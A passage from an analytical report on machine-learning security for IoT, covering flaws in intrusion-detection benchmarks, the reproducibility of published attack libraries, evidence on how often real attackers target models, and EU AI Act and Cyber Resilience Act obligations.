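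| The same without addresses | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Behaviour only, such as packet sizes and timing | 92.6 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3 | 97.4 | 90.6 |

Timestamps had the clearest effect. Adding them raised LightGBM's detection rate for the relay attack from 36% to 99.5%, although the time of day when a researcher ran an experiment has no bearing on how to recognise the attack. Timestamps didn't help the linear model, probably because such a model can't easily pick out several separate time periods.

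The addresses mattered less than one would expect, since removing them alone barely changed the scores. Also removing port numbers and protocol details raised the scores by four points, but this is weak evidence because most scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. Roy and Minu also say that detectors caught 28% of one stealthy attack by memorising the attacker's address, and none of it without the address. But the test without the address also left out port numbers and protocol details, so the detectors could have relied on any of the three.

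These results strengthen the earlier doubt about the random forest that Raj and colleagues tested. Its features included timestamps, and the team split the flows at random between training and testing.

Dividing flows at random into training and test sets causes another problem, because flows from the same recording often closely resemble each other. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that 54.8% of the valid rows in a 39-feature version of CICIoT2023 were exact duplicates. If half of the test flows have a copy in the training data, a detector that memorises those and gets 80% of the others right will score 90% accuracy. Some repetition is realistic, since a flooding attack consists of near-identical traffic, but a test should still measure how the detector handles traffic it hasn't seen.

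*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) avoids much of this by training on the earlier part of each recording and testing on the later part. That split is not reliable for ToN-IoT, because the published file may not preserve the original order.

In Roy and Minu's tests, randomly dividing the data into training and test sets raised LightGBM's detection rate by up to 14 points. With behavioural features, however, it lowered the share of alerts that were correct from 87% to 73% and macro-F1, an overall score, by four points. A leak between training and test data can therefore inflate one measure and not another, which is a reason to report both missed attacks and false alarms.

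### Testing on another network

A stricter test is to train a detector on data from one network and run it on another. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was the best model when training and test data came from the same dataset. When it was trained on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and tested on ToN-IoT, its accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing "benign" or "attack" at random.

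*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites results in which four classifiers with near-perfect scores on one company-network dataset did no better than chance on three variants of it. It also cites detectors for industrial IoT that lost up to 30 points of macro-F1 when applied to another dataset.

The change of network explains only part of this loss. The forest also had fewer features in the second test, because the two datasets don't record the same things. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) tried to fit several datasets to a common list of 46 features and could fill only 18 of them for BoT-IoT, which its makers had recorded with a different tool. A company that installs one product everywhere would measure traffic the same way at every site, but it would still have to expect worse results than the published ones, and probably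 many more false alarms, until it had retrained the detector on local traffic.

Published evasion rates can understate the danger to deployed systems, because an intruder may get past a detector without altering the attack if the detector wasn't trained on that network. But a high evasion rate against a detector that relies on timestamps doesn't show that the same attack would beat a better detector.

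### Sixty-five code libraries

Liu and colleagues tried to run 65 published code libraries for attacks and defences, and marked 54 as having run.

| Type of attack | Libraries tested | Marked as run |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 13 | 12 |
| Evasion | 16 | 16 |
| Reconstruction | 14 | 11 |
| Property inference | 8 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 8 | 6 |
| Poisoning | 6 | 6 |

Two of the reconstruction libraries marked as run also have the note "Debugging failed", so 52 may be a more accurate total. Most of the others needed repairs before they would run. Property inference had the worst results, so claims in that area that rest on a single paper warrant some caution.

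A library may run without reproducing the result reported in its paper. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the main program finished and what it printed. They also reduced some settings to save time, which could have weakened the attacks.

The membership-inference results were modest. The attack accuracies included in the output ranged from 50% to 75%, and guessing would give about 50% if half the candidates were members. The lowest figure came from MemGuard, a defence, so it indicates that the defence worked. Two unofficial versions of the 2017 shadow-model attack reached 71% and 56% on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, which shows how much accuracy depends on the implementation and the target model. These accuracies are averages, which can hide a few confident identifications.

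The datasets that Liu and colleagues list consist mainly of photographs, faces, census records and film ratings, and include no IoT traffic or readings from household or factory sensors. Their tests therefore don't support their recommendation of most of the libraries for real IoT applications. The tests do show that much of the code is available to anyone willing to repair it.

### Whether attackers use these methods

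Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks and guesswork. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple: blurred or cropped logos, a company name in a different style, or no logo at all. The researchers concede that they can't be certain how these pages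 were made.

The study's choice of pages is a bigger weakness. A well-optimised adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it was unlikely to find sophisticated ones.

The number of queries an attack makes may be a poor measure of the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries, but its two members took 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see what their rivals did. One person who used 608 queries finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, probably in a largely automated attack.

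Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that breaking into the computer that holds a model is easier than copying the model through careful queries. The group that copied a Flock camera's storage took roughly the first approach. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks with reported success rates above 95% in fewer than 1,000 queries worked less well against real cloud services. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the most practical attacks on traffic detectors are blind changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

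An attack can be dangerous without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes and keep the best, and ordinary packing defeated one commercial antivirus engine most of the time. Perhaps defenders should focus more on which changes an attacker can make than on which method the attacker uses.

The argument also fits some IoT products better than others. A phishing detector or a company's intrusion detector is hidden from outsiders, who may not learn why it blocked them. But an attacker can buy a doorbell camera and test it in private for months.

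### What practitioners and incident records report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on a model.

Three of the five reported cases involved evasion. In one, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. The other two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. The last two cases involved poisoning. In one of these, a partner company's employees feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which a filter for unusual network traffic would not have detected.

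Of the other 19, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power. The respondents came from many industries, and some were recruited through online groups, so these shares can't be applied to makers of IoT devices.

Public lists of attacks should also be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks, mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE. It notes that academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, even if the target was a real product, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

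The 2026 camera incidents described earlier fit this pattern. No report shows that the intruders attacked a trained model, and the drive in the patterned car was a public demonstration.

### Why attacks may go unrecorded

A lack of recorded incidents is stronger evidence that an attack has not happened for some attacks than for others. People notice a drained battery or a flood of false alarms and may investigate. But a fooled intrusion detector raises no alert, membership inference looks like ordinary use of a service, and only the attacker sees the measurements taken from a purchased chip. Even if a company later discovers a break-in, it may never investigate why its model missed it.

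Many people would also not recognise such an attack. Only 29% of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found through interviews that practitioners knew few of them well. The database search could likewise miss attacks, because a report of a fooled camera may not contain the words "adversarial machine learning".

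AI tools may also change which attacks are worth an attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an evasion attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks, rather than the optimisation. AI coding agents can now do much of that engineering, including repairing old research code. But they also make simple attacks easier, and a criminal who can still log in with a factory-set password has no reason to train a substitute model. More sophisticated attacks seem most likely where simple ones no longer work and a model is the main obstacle.

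### EU rules for AI systems and connected products

European law already requires some manufacturers to plan for these attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name attacks that increase energy use or delay, although its general requirement that systems resist attempts to alter their performance could cover them.

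These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Many IoT models will fall outside Article 15 even then. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a model that monitors water pressure at a waterworks to prevent accidents could qualify. But the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so an intrusion detector at the same waterworks normally would not.

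The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers far more devices, because it applies to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of new products, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect stored data, and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Encrypted storage and unique passwords would block several of the easiest ways to reach a model, but the Act doesn't clearly require a manufacturer to retrain a detector that has merely become outdated.

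Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, even if the product was already on the market before that date. These reports could improve the record of attacks on IoT devices, but they are not automatically public, and a manufacturer can report only what it notices.

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If a model was tested on a random split of laboratory recordings, the declared accuracy could be far higher than what the buyer will get in use.
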